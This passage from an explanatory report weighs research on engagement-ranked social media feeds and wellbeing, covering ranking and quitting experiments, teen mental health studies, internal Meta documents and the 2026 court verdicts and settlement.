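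Hiding toxic posts increased symptoms by 0.15 SD. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points, and symptoms were still higher after 12 weeks. Hiding posts at random had no such effect. Hiding toxic posts also increased loneliness by 0.34 SD, which the researchers think may explain much of the result. People learn from a friend's angry post what those around them are arguing about, and hiding it can leave them feeling left out. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where discussions centre on topics.

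This is a surprisingly large effect for an extension that worked only on desktop browsers, and the main analysis includes fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled. The less toxic bridging feed, which about 1,400 people used, changed wellbeing by only 0.003 ± 0.05 SD. Both results could be right, because that feed ranked toxic posts lower rather than removing them, and its survey measured how cheerful and rested people felt rather than clinical symptoms. The mental health result needs replicating before anyone treats toxic posts as good for their readers, but it is a reason not to assume that making a feed less engaging always leaves people better off.

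The researchers suggest that platforms could put a warning on toxic posts and let users decide whether to open them, or moderate posts from acquaintances more lightly than those from influencers and institutions.

### The sleep reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied 200,000 of the platform's users, half from a randomly chosen group whose feeds favoured these clips.

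For that group, the platform changed the ranking of the reminders between 1 and 5 a.m.:

score = usual score + b

The boost made a reminder more likely to reach the feed but didn't guarantee it. The platform removed the boost for each person once one of the clips had appeared in their feed. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the platform stopped boosting the clips.

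Luo and colleagues think the campaign accidentally gave the recommender data on what some people liked. Suppose the platform shows a clip only if it predicts at least a 5% chance that the viewer will finish it. It estimates that one viewer has a 2% chance of finishing a celebrity clip, when the true figure is 20%. It therefore never shows this viewer such a clip and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. The boost gets one sleep reminder into the feed, and the viewer watches it all. The platform adds this response to its training data, and the estimate rises to 8%. Ordinary celebrity clips can now reach the feed without a boost, and the viewer's responses to those raise the estimate further.

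This is the same problem as the undiscovered favourites in Besbes and colleagues' model, except that here the platform discovered them by accident. After the campaign, it gave more weight to related content in these users' feeds. This supports the explanation and would be hard to account for if people had only enjoyed the novelty of the reminders.

The size of the effect is harder to believe. If the 14.75% is an average across everyone in the group, including the four-fifths who never received a reminder, late-night use must have risen by about 90% among the people the boost reached. That is a large increase for one short clip to cause. The main measures also record time on the app, not sleep. The platform may well have learned to show people videos they preferred, but watching those videos at three in the morning may be worse for them.

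A campaign can therefore change a recommender as well as its users, if it produces responses that the model learns from. The toxicity experiment had no visible effect on the recommenders. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube kept selecting posts of almost the same average toxicity for both groups, even though one group never saw most of the toxic posts.

### What companies have learned from their own tests

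In a 2022 post, *Notifications: why less is more*, Facebook's analysts described a test in which they sent some users far fewer notifications, keeping those each person was likely to care about most. People used the app less at first, but over about a year their use unexpectedly recovered and then rose above that of the comparison group. They were also more satisfied. A test of only a few weeks would have shown just the drop in use, which would have led the company to go back to sending more notifications.

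Companies can also ask people about individual posts. A platform might show a small sample of users the question "Was this post worth your time?", train a model to predict the answer for everyone else, and add that prediction to the post score:

score = engagement score + w × predicted chance of "yes"

The weight w determines how much engagement the company will give up for a post that people say is worthwhile. Platforms can add similar weights for other signs of quality, such as a publisher's reliability or approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

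Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking by engagement and non-engagement signals*, collected what industry experts had learned from using these signals. They concluded that adding quality signals and survey answers can keep more people coming back than ranking by engagement alone. This is encouraging, but much of the evidence comes from companies' own tests, which outsiders can't check.

Ranking posts by predicted engagement can promote posts that users say they dislike. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Ranking by predicted survey answers would move these posts down the feed.

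### Why short tests can mislead

People can take a long time to respond fully to a change. In Pandora's experiment, the effect of extra ads took more than a year to level off. In the test of badly matched ads that Beknazar-Yuzbashev describes, the fall in time on Facebook was not statistically significant in the first six weeks, and the evidence for it was still tentative after 19. Users may need several bad visits before they come less often. The sleep reminder test shows another source of delay, because a recommender may keep changing after the test has ended.

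Small harms can also add up without any single test detecting them. Suppose a company makes 20 changes in a year, each of which raises time spent by a measurable amount and lowers satisfaction by 0.005 SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting one of those falls, it would need survey answers from about 630,000 people in each group. Detecting the combined fall of 0.1 SD would take fewer than 1,600 people per group, but only if the company had kept some users on the old version all year.

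Moehring and colleagues, a group of researchers and former platform employees, want companies to run holdout experiments continuously, each lasting at least 12 months. Companies would have to publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. They would also have to disclose how they measure long-term value to users and how they judge their product teams. Teams rewarded for raising usage this quarter have little reason to wait a year for results that may be unfavourable.

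Stray and colleagues think six months was probably enough for their experiment, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to ranking changes in about three months. Pandora's results suggest that this won't always be true, and a year seems a sensible minimum for testing a major change. Even a year-long test would reveal only the outcomes the company measured, and would miss much of the effect on what creators post.

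### How large is the trade-off?

The cost to Facebook looks substantial. Time spent there fell by about 7% with the bridging rankings and 9% when the extension hid toxic posts, compared with about 21% under the chronological feed in 2020. If Meta's advertising revenue across all its apps also fell by 7%, the company would lose about $4.4 billion a quarter. This estimate is probably too high, because the experiments covered only Facebook in desktop browsers, and a smaller supply of ads might raise their price. But Meta told investors about a rise of just 0.15% in Instagram sessions, so its product teams would be unlikely to ignore a loss of several per cent.

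On X, hiding toxic posts made no clear difference to time spent, and four of the five alternative rankings appeared to increase it. X might be able to show its users less hostility without losing much money, if any.

The benefit to users is harder to find than the loss to Facebook. The new rankings made people slightly less hostile to the other party, which may matter across a whole country, but they didn't make the average user feel better. Hiding toxic posts made other people's posts more civil and may have made some users lonelier. So far, these experiments show a trade-off between engagement and civility more clearly than one between engagement and wellbeing.

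Facebook's notification test and the industry's experience with surveys suggest that some changes can eventually benefit both users and the company. But companies choose which tests to disclose, so outsiders don't know how many similar changes pleased users but lost money.

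## What quitting experiments and population studies show about wellbeing

Experiments that pay people to quit a platform measure the effect of the whole product. Surveys that compare heavy users with light ones are weaker evidence, because they show how wellbeing varies with time spent but not why. Neither method can show how much of any harm comes from how the feed is ranked. But they cover many more people than the tests of ranking do, including teenagers, whom those tests mostly left out.

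### Paying people to leave

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left gained about an hour a day, spent some of it with family and friends, and knew less about the news. Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations compared with people who stayed. The main comparison covered about 1,600 people, all of whom used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to leave for a month in exchange for $102.

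Two years later a larger team, including Meta staff, ran the biggest experiment of this kind so far, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Afterwards, participants said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

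Some people took the offer and logged in anyway. On a typical day, 15–20% of the group paid to quit used the platform, against about 90% of the others. The researchers allowed for this roughly as follows:

effect of quitting = gap in wellbeing between the groups ÷ share of normal use that the offer removed

For Facebook, dividing the gap of about 0.052 SD by the share, 0.87, gives an improvement in emotional state of 0.060 SD from quitting. That would move the median user ahead of 52.4% of the group. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 SD, which is statistically significant when tested alone but not after correcting for the 61 outcomes the project tested. Psychological treatments such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average. Quitting Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and quitting Instagram about 15%.

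The researchers also tracked the phones of participants who agreed. People who quit Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but only 9 fewer minutes across all apps. People who quit Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, but about as long on their phones as before. The rest of the time went to TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and other apps, several of which also rank by engagement. Someone who replaces Instagram with TikTok still uses an engagement-ranked feed, so the experiment provides little evidence about life without engagement ranking. Participants could also keep using Messenger and WhatsApp, so those who quit Facebook gave up its feed but could still message friends privately.

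Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD, more than twice as much as in any other group. The gain from leaving Facebook was larger among people over 35. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, and the differences between the Instagram groups could have arisen by chance (p = 0.06), so the result for young women is tentative but worth testing in another experiment.

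### What the volunteers knew

Participants know whether they have quit Facebook, so those who already believe that social media is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to. Asking the comparison group to quit for one week helped with this, because everyone then saw themselves as taking part in a study about quitting. But one group still earned up to $125 more than the other, which could also have improved their mood.

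The volunteers were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one in 500 were in the main sample. Everyone in it had agreed to leave Facebook for $25 a week, which excluded the people who would miss it most. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble ordinary users in politics, education and several other characteristics, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences.

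Five extra weeks is also a short time, and it's hard to say which way this biases the result. People who leave for good might slowly build a better social life, or they might lose touch with friends who organise everything on Instagram. The participants' friends stayed on the platform, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a whole town left together.

Seven earlier experiments asked people to stay away for at least a week. Their estimates range from 0.02 SD to 0.47 SD, and the largest came from a study of only 140 people. Allcott and colleagues averaged them, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and got 0.11 SD. All the estimates, old and new, point to a benefit from quitting, though the bigger experiments mostly found smaller benefits.

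### Separating habit from lack of self-control

A person may spend two hours a day on social media because they enjoy it, out of habit, or because they keep failing to stop. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) use an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults to distinguish between these reasons. An app on participants' Android phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers call all of this "social media", including the browsers.

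Researchers paid one random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their daily use, for three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group was still using these apps for 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. Using less now made people use less later, which economists call habit formation.

Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app, starting the next day. Although nobody paid them to, 89% of this group set limits, which suggests imperfect self-control, since someone with perfect self-control could just close the app. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

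Habit makes weak self-control more costly. A stripped-down version of the reasoning is:

use now = intended use + temptation + h × use in the previous period

Over time, use settles at (intended use + temptation) ÷ (1 − h), where h is the strength of the habit. Suppose intended use is 60 minutes a day, temptation adds 20, and h is 0.2. Use then settles at 100 minutes a day. Without temptation it would settle at 75, so temptation accounts for 25 minutes, though it directly adds only 20.

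Using a fuller model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate depends on the model as well as the experiment, and it is about twice the drop that the limits produced. The gap is plausible because participants consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones, and people who don't foresee temptation will set limits that are too loose.

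Participants also varied widely around this average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

Both treatments made people report fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone mindlessly. The bonus improved overall wellbeing by 0.09 SD, and the limits by 0.04 SD, which was not statistically significant. People mainly reported better concentration. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety didn't change significantly. The 2020 quitting experiments also found a small benefit from using less, but in those, happiness improved more than anything else the researchers asked about.

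These results support the two-system model's assumption that people often keep scrolling when they would rather have stopped, but they don't show why. The experiment didn't change anyone's feed, and people have trouble switching off television too. The researchers say more work is needed to separate features people are glad to have from those that only make it harder to stop.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

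Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) show in *Product market traps in social media* that asking people how much money they would want in return for giving up a platform can give the wrong answer about whether its value is positive or negative. In 2023 they asked more than 1,000 American college students about giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks in three situations. The table gives the average answers from each platform's users.

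| What happens for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits and nobody else does | Want to receive $55 | Want to receive $47 |
| The student quits, and the researchers offer the other participants at the same university money to quit too | Want to receive $39 | Want to receive $37 |
| All participants at the university quit, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

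By the usual measure, TikTok is worth $55 a month to these students. But they would also give up $24 to be rid of it, so long as everyone else lost it too. The two answers fit together if being the only one without TikTok is very unpleasant:

payment to quit alone = value of using the app − value of being left out

Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off using it but would be $79 worse off if they alone stayed away, so they keep using it. The researchers call this a product market trap. The $55 difference is the cost of being left out. For Instagram, that cost is $53.

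When students who didn't use the platforms were included, the average amount students would pay to be rid of each platform rose to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. Among users who wanted everyone to quit, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram said fear of missing out was their main reason for staying.

The students had some reason to answer honestly, because the researchers might act on their answers. But the mass exit would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up. Participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram, according to the fuller account in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). Those who thought it more likely were more willing to pay, so the researchers probably underestimated the size of the trap because some participants doubted the plan.

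The researchers also asked students the same questions about map apps, to check whether they just disliked technology companies or other people staring at phones. Students wanted map apps to exist, which rules out a general dislike of phone apps, though not a particular dislike of TikTok.

The survey answers don't match the payments very well. About 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, 46% would pay and 57% would prefer a world without it. Some people may want a month's break for the whole campus but not abolition, or the reverse. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the quitting study, so the exact dollar amounts are a poor guide to users in general. The change of sign matters more, especially for TikTok, where it is large.

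If the result holds more widely, the amount someone must be paid to leave a platform overstates what they gain from its existence. The ad holdout on Facebook is less affected, because it compared the valuations of two groups whose friends were equally likely to be there. The trap is a bigger problem for the argument that companies must please users to keep them. People who stay to avoid being left out will tolerate a lot, and Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can even gain by making it worse to be off the platform.

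It may also explain why people in the 2018 experiment who had just had a happier month without Facebook still wanted a significant sum to stay off it for another. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes this result in the *World Happiness Report 2026*, edited by Helliwell, Layard and colleagues. It makes more sense if the sum partly measures the discomfort of being the only one to leave than if it measures happiness alone.

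### When Facebook came to college

Researchers can use Facebook's early expansion to study what happens when a whole community joins. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before admitting the general public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched Facebook's arrival dates at 775 American colleges with a long-running survey of students' health.

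The researchers compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Suppose an index of poor mental health rose by 0.10 SD in the first group and 0.02 SD in the second. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, Facebook caused the 0.08 SD difference. The researchers' actual estimate was 0.085 SD, which they equate to a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%.

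The effect was larger among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness, and it grew over time after Facebook arrived. It was also stronger for students who lived off campus or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. The researchers think Facebook made it easier for students to compare their social lives unfavourably with other people's. After it arrived, students believed their peers drank more alcohol, but not that they used more of other drugs.

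This estimate includes the effects on students who never joined, which quitting experiments miss. But Facebook then consisted mainly of profiles and lists of friends. It had no feed, so if the result is right, a social network can make people feel worse without engagement ranking or any other algorithm choosing what they see.

The estimate by Braghieri and colleagues relies on the assumption that the colleges would have changed in the same way without Facebook. Dean Eckles, who used to work at Facebook, questions this in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023). Colleges like Harvard and Duke got Facebook early, while many of those that got it last were community colleges. Students at the early colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the effect that Braghieri and colleagues attribute to Facebook. Groups that differ this much at the start may well diverge further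 for other reasons.

Without the earliest group of colleges, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD with a standard error of 0.040, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.02 and 0.14. Leaving out the last group also makes the result statistically insignificant. Braghieri and colleagues replied that the earliest colleges had Facebook for longest and had more students at risk, so leaving them out could hide a real effect. Eckles answered that a group at higher risk might have got worse anyway. The study also compares students at the same college who had lived with Facebook for different lengths of time, which avoids this objection but has other weaknesses. It remains one of the best attempts to measure the effect on a whole community, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

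### The argument over teenagers

Most research on teenagers uses surveys that ask how long they spend online and how they feel. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three large surveys and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues later reanalysed the same kind of data, but looked only at social media and separated girls from boys. They found a considerably stronger link with poor mental health.

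The percentage of variation that something explains is a poor guide to whether it matters. If half of a population received psychological treatment with the average effect of 0.27 SD, the treatment would explain less than 2% of the variation in wellbeing. An effect as large as that of quitting Facebook would explain about 0.1%. The 0.4% figure therefore shows that most of the variation in teenagers' wellbeing comes from other factors, but not that social media is harmless.

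The newest large dataset comes from PISA, an international study of 15-year-olds, which in 2022 asked more than 270,000 of them in 47 countries about their lives. In Western Europe, girls who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost a full point lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than girls who used it for less than an hour. The gap for girls elsewhere was about half as large. For boys, the gap was almost half a point in Western Europe and close to zero in the other countries.

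Unhappy teenagers may also go online more, or something else may cause both. In the UK and Ireland, the gap in life satisfaction between girls who felt they belonged at school and girls who didn't was four times the gap between light and heavy users of social media. A girl with no friends at school might spend her evenings on TikTok as a result.

Researchers use panel studies, which follow the same children for several years, to test whether heavier social media use comes before poor mental health or after it. Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's use of social media rose above their own average, symptoms of depression tended to increase the next year, while earlier symptoms didn't predict later use. But a University of Manchester team that followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 found no sign that heavier use led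 to more anxiety or depression a year later.

More surveys may not settle this. In their 2020 quitting experiments, Allcott and colleagues also estimated the effects of social media from correlations alone, either between people or within the same person over time. Both methods gave wrong answers, sometimes even about whether social media helped or hurt, and the errors went in both directions. The participants were adults, but there's little reason to expect the methods to work better on teenagers.

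The figures below, from the international chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026), show how people under 25 in different countries rated their lives on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2020–2025 compared with 2006–2011.

| Region | Change in life rating | Used social media in the past 30 days (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | −0.81 | 95.5% |
| Western Europe | −0.31 | 96.0% |
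| UK and Ireland | −0.42 | 99.7% |
| Latin America | +0.26 | 90.3% |

Almost all young people in these places use social media, but young people have become unhappier in only some of the places. The measure of use is crude, because it counts anyone who used social media at least once in a month, whether for ten minutes or ten hours. Still, the chapter concludes that patterns of use can't account for the large falls in wellbeing in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. However, the report's executive summary calls heavy use "an important part of the explanation" in some countries, which is hard to reconcile with the chapter's conclusion.

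In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that social media is not reasonably safe for adolescents and that it caused the decline in their mental health that began in the early 2010s. They say these are separate questions that have become confused. On safety, they cite seven kinds of evidence, from surveys of teachers to natural experiments, and they include direct harms such as cyberbullying and sexual blackmail. Their case on safety is the stronger one, because a child who is blackmailed on Instagram has suffered a serious harm even if the average user is no unhappier, and regardless of how countries compare.

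Expert reviews haven't resolved the dispute either. In another chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski examined three prominent reports on social media and adolescents. The reports reached different conclusions. They cited similar kinds of research, but fewer than 1% of their sources overlapped.

### Messaging and scrolling

A few surveys address feed ranking more closely by asking what people do online. In PISA, teenagers who spent time on communication, news, learning or making things tended to be more satisfied with their lives, while those who spent it on social media, games or browsing for fun tended to be less satisfied. Very high use of any of these activities was associated with lower satisfaction.

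In data from Latin America, people who used platforms designed mainly for keeping in touch tended to be happier, while heavy users of platforms with algorithmic feeds and influencers tended to have lower satisfaction. In the Middle East and North Africa, the platforms with the worst associations with wellbeing were those where people mostly look at pictures and videos, often by influencers, and seldom post.

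This pattern could arise because engagement-ranked feeds do harm and messages from friends do good, or because people with close friends have more reason to send messages and people with nobody to talk to have more time to scroll. The platforms also differ in content as well as ranking, and a service full of strangers' holiday videos would invite unfavourable comparisons in any order. The Manchester team asked pupils separately about chatting and scrolling, and found that neither seemed to lead to worse mental health later. Experiments that changed only the ranking, such as Gauthier and colleagues' study on X, have found little or no effect on wellbeing.

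### What an average can hide

The average wellbeing gain of 0.06 SD in the 2020 experiment doesn't show how the effects of quitting Facebook varied between people. The average would be the same if one person in ten gained 0.6 SD and the rest gained nothing, if everyone gained 0.06 SD, or if a fifth of people gained 0.5 SD and the others each lost 0.05 SD. These possibilities call for very different responses.

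The PISA data suggest that averages hide differences at the extremes. The heaviest social media users were more likely than light users to rate their lives a perfect 10, and also more likely to rate them 4 or below. This pattern was especially clear among boys. Teenagers who never used social media were also more likely than light users to give ratings at either extreme.

Small average effects can still matter when billions of people use a product. The Happier Lives Institute, a research charity, makes this argument about an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which many scholars would call trivial (reported in WellBeing International, 2026). The estimated effect of Facebook's arrival at colleges is about that size. At a university with 20,000 students, a rise of two percentage points would mean 400 more people with depression.

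Researchers disagree about who those people would be. The 2018 experiment found that quitting Facebook helped people more if they were already unhappy, and the college study also found larger effects among students at risk. The much larger 2020 experiments found no significant difference in effect between people who started out happy and those who didn't. The findings on age also conflict. A European study that used local internet speeds to estimate the effect of going online found the most harm among people born since the late 1990s and a slight benefit among the oldest. Quitting Facebook, however, helped people over 35 more than younger people. The European study covered all internet use, and the harm to young people may come from other platforms, such as Instagram or TikTok. Nobody has yet run a large quitting experiment on TikTok, or with anyone under 18.

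## Internal company documents and court cases

Meta can run experiments on its users that outsiders can't match, and the public has learned about some of them only through leaks and lawsuits. In American courts, each side can make the other hand over relevant records before a trial. These records can show what managers knew, which tests they ran, and why they chose one design over another. But lawyers quote the passages that help their case, and a striking sentence may come from one worried analyst whose colleagues disagreed.

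### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", particularly between friends and family, over videos and articles that people viewed passively. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. In late 2017 the company had already begun showing fewer viral videos, which cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user.

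Documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, suggest a second motive. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article that drew on them, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported that people had been commenting, liking and resharing less during 2017, which worried the company. Facebook was therefore willing to give up some viewing time, which it replaced with another kind of engagement.

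Its internal points system worked roughly like this:

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction (such as love or anger), or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Substantial comment, or a reshare with added text | 30 |

Six angry reactions were therefore worth more than 29 likes. Facebook also adjusted the points for the relationship between the people involved.

Staff soon found that publishers and political parties were changing what they posted. One party in Poland told Facebook's researchers that the new ranking had led it to go from half negative posts to 80%. Experiments on individual users would miss this kind of change. But the figure is the party's own estimate, and it may have blamed the ranking for a campaign it would have run anyway.

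The documents contain better evidence about the anger reaction. Merrill and Oremus reported in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) that Facebook's data scientists had found posts with many angry reactions disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Facebook cut the value of an angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before.

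In this case, a less harmful ranking seems to have caused no loss that the company measured. Other changes would have reduced engagement. Staff had found that giving less weight to the predicted number of later reshares reduced misinformation about politics and health, and Facebook made that change for those two subjects. According to an employee's note from April 2020, Zuckerberg did not want to extend it to other subjects if that meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. The note is a second-hand account of his view, but fairly direct evidence that managers weighed a known harm against an engagement target.

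Facebook replied that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, and that divisions in the United States had been growing for decades. The documents don't contradict this. They show that the company knew its formula had side effects and left parts of the formula in place for two years or more, but not how much angrier it made anyone.

### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta's researchers worked with the survey company Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of the effects of deactivating Facebook. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports on a court filing in which lawyers for American school districts described the study. People who stopped using Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less. According to the lawyers, Meta then called off further work and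 decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results.

Some staff disagreed. Firstpost quotes one employee who wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee asked whether Meta risked looking like the cigarette makers that hid evidence of harm.

Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*. A spokesperson told *Time* magazine in November 2025 that Meta had planned the study as a pair of one-week pilots, and that the only people who felt less depressed, anxious or lonely were those who already believed Facebook was bad for them.

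Participants' expectations are a reasonable concern in any quitting experiment. Suppose 40% of participants believed Facebook was bad for them and improved by 0.15 SD, while the rest didn't change. The average improvement would be 0.06 SD, the same as in the large Facebook quitting experiment that Allcott and colleagues ran later that year. The believers may have felt better because they expected to, or because Facebook really was bad for them. Asking them how they feel can't separate these explanations. Recording how long they slept might help, since expectations should affect sleep less than they affect survey answers.

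But a flaw of this kind is normally a reason to design a better study, and Meta staff did work on the larger experiments by Allcott and colleagues, which also found a small benefit from leaving Facebook. Project Mercury therefore adds little to estimates of how Facebook affects people. It matters mainly for legal reasons, because it supports the claim that Meta had evidence of harm and did not tell the public.

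### Two accounts of hidden likes

Meta's Project Daisy, a project to hide the number of likes on posts, can look very different depending on which internal document someone quotes. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, uses internal documents to trace the project's development. Facebook and Instagram introduced it in November 2019 to relieve the stress that teenagers felt about how many likes they got. The documents suggest that Meta also hoped it would improve the company's reputation.

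The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that hiding likes had not changed Meta's overall measures of wellbeing, but that executives still saw it as good publicity. According to *Time*, the school districts' lawyers later quoted a more favourable result, that hiding likes made people less likely to feel worse about themselves. The lawyers said Meta backed away from the plan because it hurt usage figures.

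Taken alone, the first account describes a public relations exercise, and the second describes a useful protection that Meta abandoned for profit. Both sets of findings could be accurate. Hiding likes might reduce one unpleasant feeling without changing a general measure of wellbeing, which would fit Iyer and Schroeder's argument that broad surveys miss specific bad experiences. A reader would need the full results to judge, including the number of participants and the number of outcomes tested.

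### The verdicts of March 2026

Juries ruled against Meta in New Mexico on 24 March and in Los Angeles on 25 March (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026).

New Mexico's attorney general had accused Meta of misleading the public about safety and exposing children to sexual exploitation. Much of the case concerned dangerous adults and false assurances, so the verdict provides little evidence about engagement ranking. A New Mexico judge later ordered Meta to change its products. Jackson (2026) compares the two sets of remedies in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* and finds that some of the court-ordered changes resemble those Meta accepted in its August settlement with other states.

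The Los Angeles case dealt more directly with design. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman identified as K.G.M., according to *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). K.G.M. said addictive features had harmed her as a child. Meta argued that she had faced serious difficulties before she used social media.

In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. On such a request, a judge decides whether the evidence could support the jury's findings, and doesn't have to agree with them. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

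A jury in a case like this decides whether a company's negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in harming one person. The negligence need not be the sole cause. Population studies estimate effects across a group, so their findings can easily differ from a jury's. Braghieri and colleagues estimated that Facebook's arrival at colleges raised the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. If that is right, and Facebook never prevented a case, it caused depression in 2 of every 27 depressed students, so the chance that it caused a randomly chosen case would be about 7%.

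A plaintiff therefore needs evidence about her own life, such as medical records, messages, and the timing of her symptoms. A jury convinced by that evidence has learned something about her but very little about the average user. Lawyers and judges also choose these early test cases from among thousands without trying to make them representative. A verdict for Meta would have been equally poor evidence that Instagram is safe.

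### The states' trial and the August settlement

Dozens of states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to drive compulsive use by children, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13. Four of them (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) went to trial in a federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026. The trial was due to last through October (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*), but Meta settled on 26 August, before Zuckerberg had testified.

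JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes Meta's main agreement as covering 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, for up to $17.1 billion. It still needed a court's approval when the attorneys general announced it. Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion. Meta says it reached agreement with 52 attorneys general, a number that seems to include Texas. Florida and New Mexico are the only states outside both deals.

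The states will get about $5 billion of the money only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by similar rules and take on comparable payments, in which case Meta's own rules also tighten. These figures come from Bansal and Hendrix and from the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

| For users under 18 | To begin with | If competitors accept similar terms |
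|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours across Facebook and Instagram | 1 hour |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Meta's payments to the states | About $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Only a parent can lift the limits. The business site Verdict describes the tighter daily limit as 60 minutes per platform. If that is correct, a teenager who uses only Instagram would lose an hour a day, while one who spends an hour on each app would lose no time.

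The settlement has several other terms for teenagers:

- Meta will pause the apps after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes.
- It will block notifications overnight and during school hours.
- It will hide the number of likes and reactions, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- It will offer a feed that isn't personalised, which shows posts in chronological order.
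- It will estimate users' ages well enough to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart.

An outside auditor will check whether Meta complies. Meta must give the auditor access to its staff, systems and raw data, and the auditor can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but Meta doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations.

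According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell reaches landmark settlement with Meta*, most of the protections are due within four to six months and the age checks within a year.

### How far the settlement reaches

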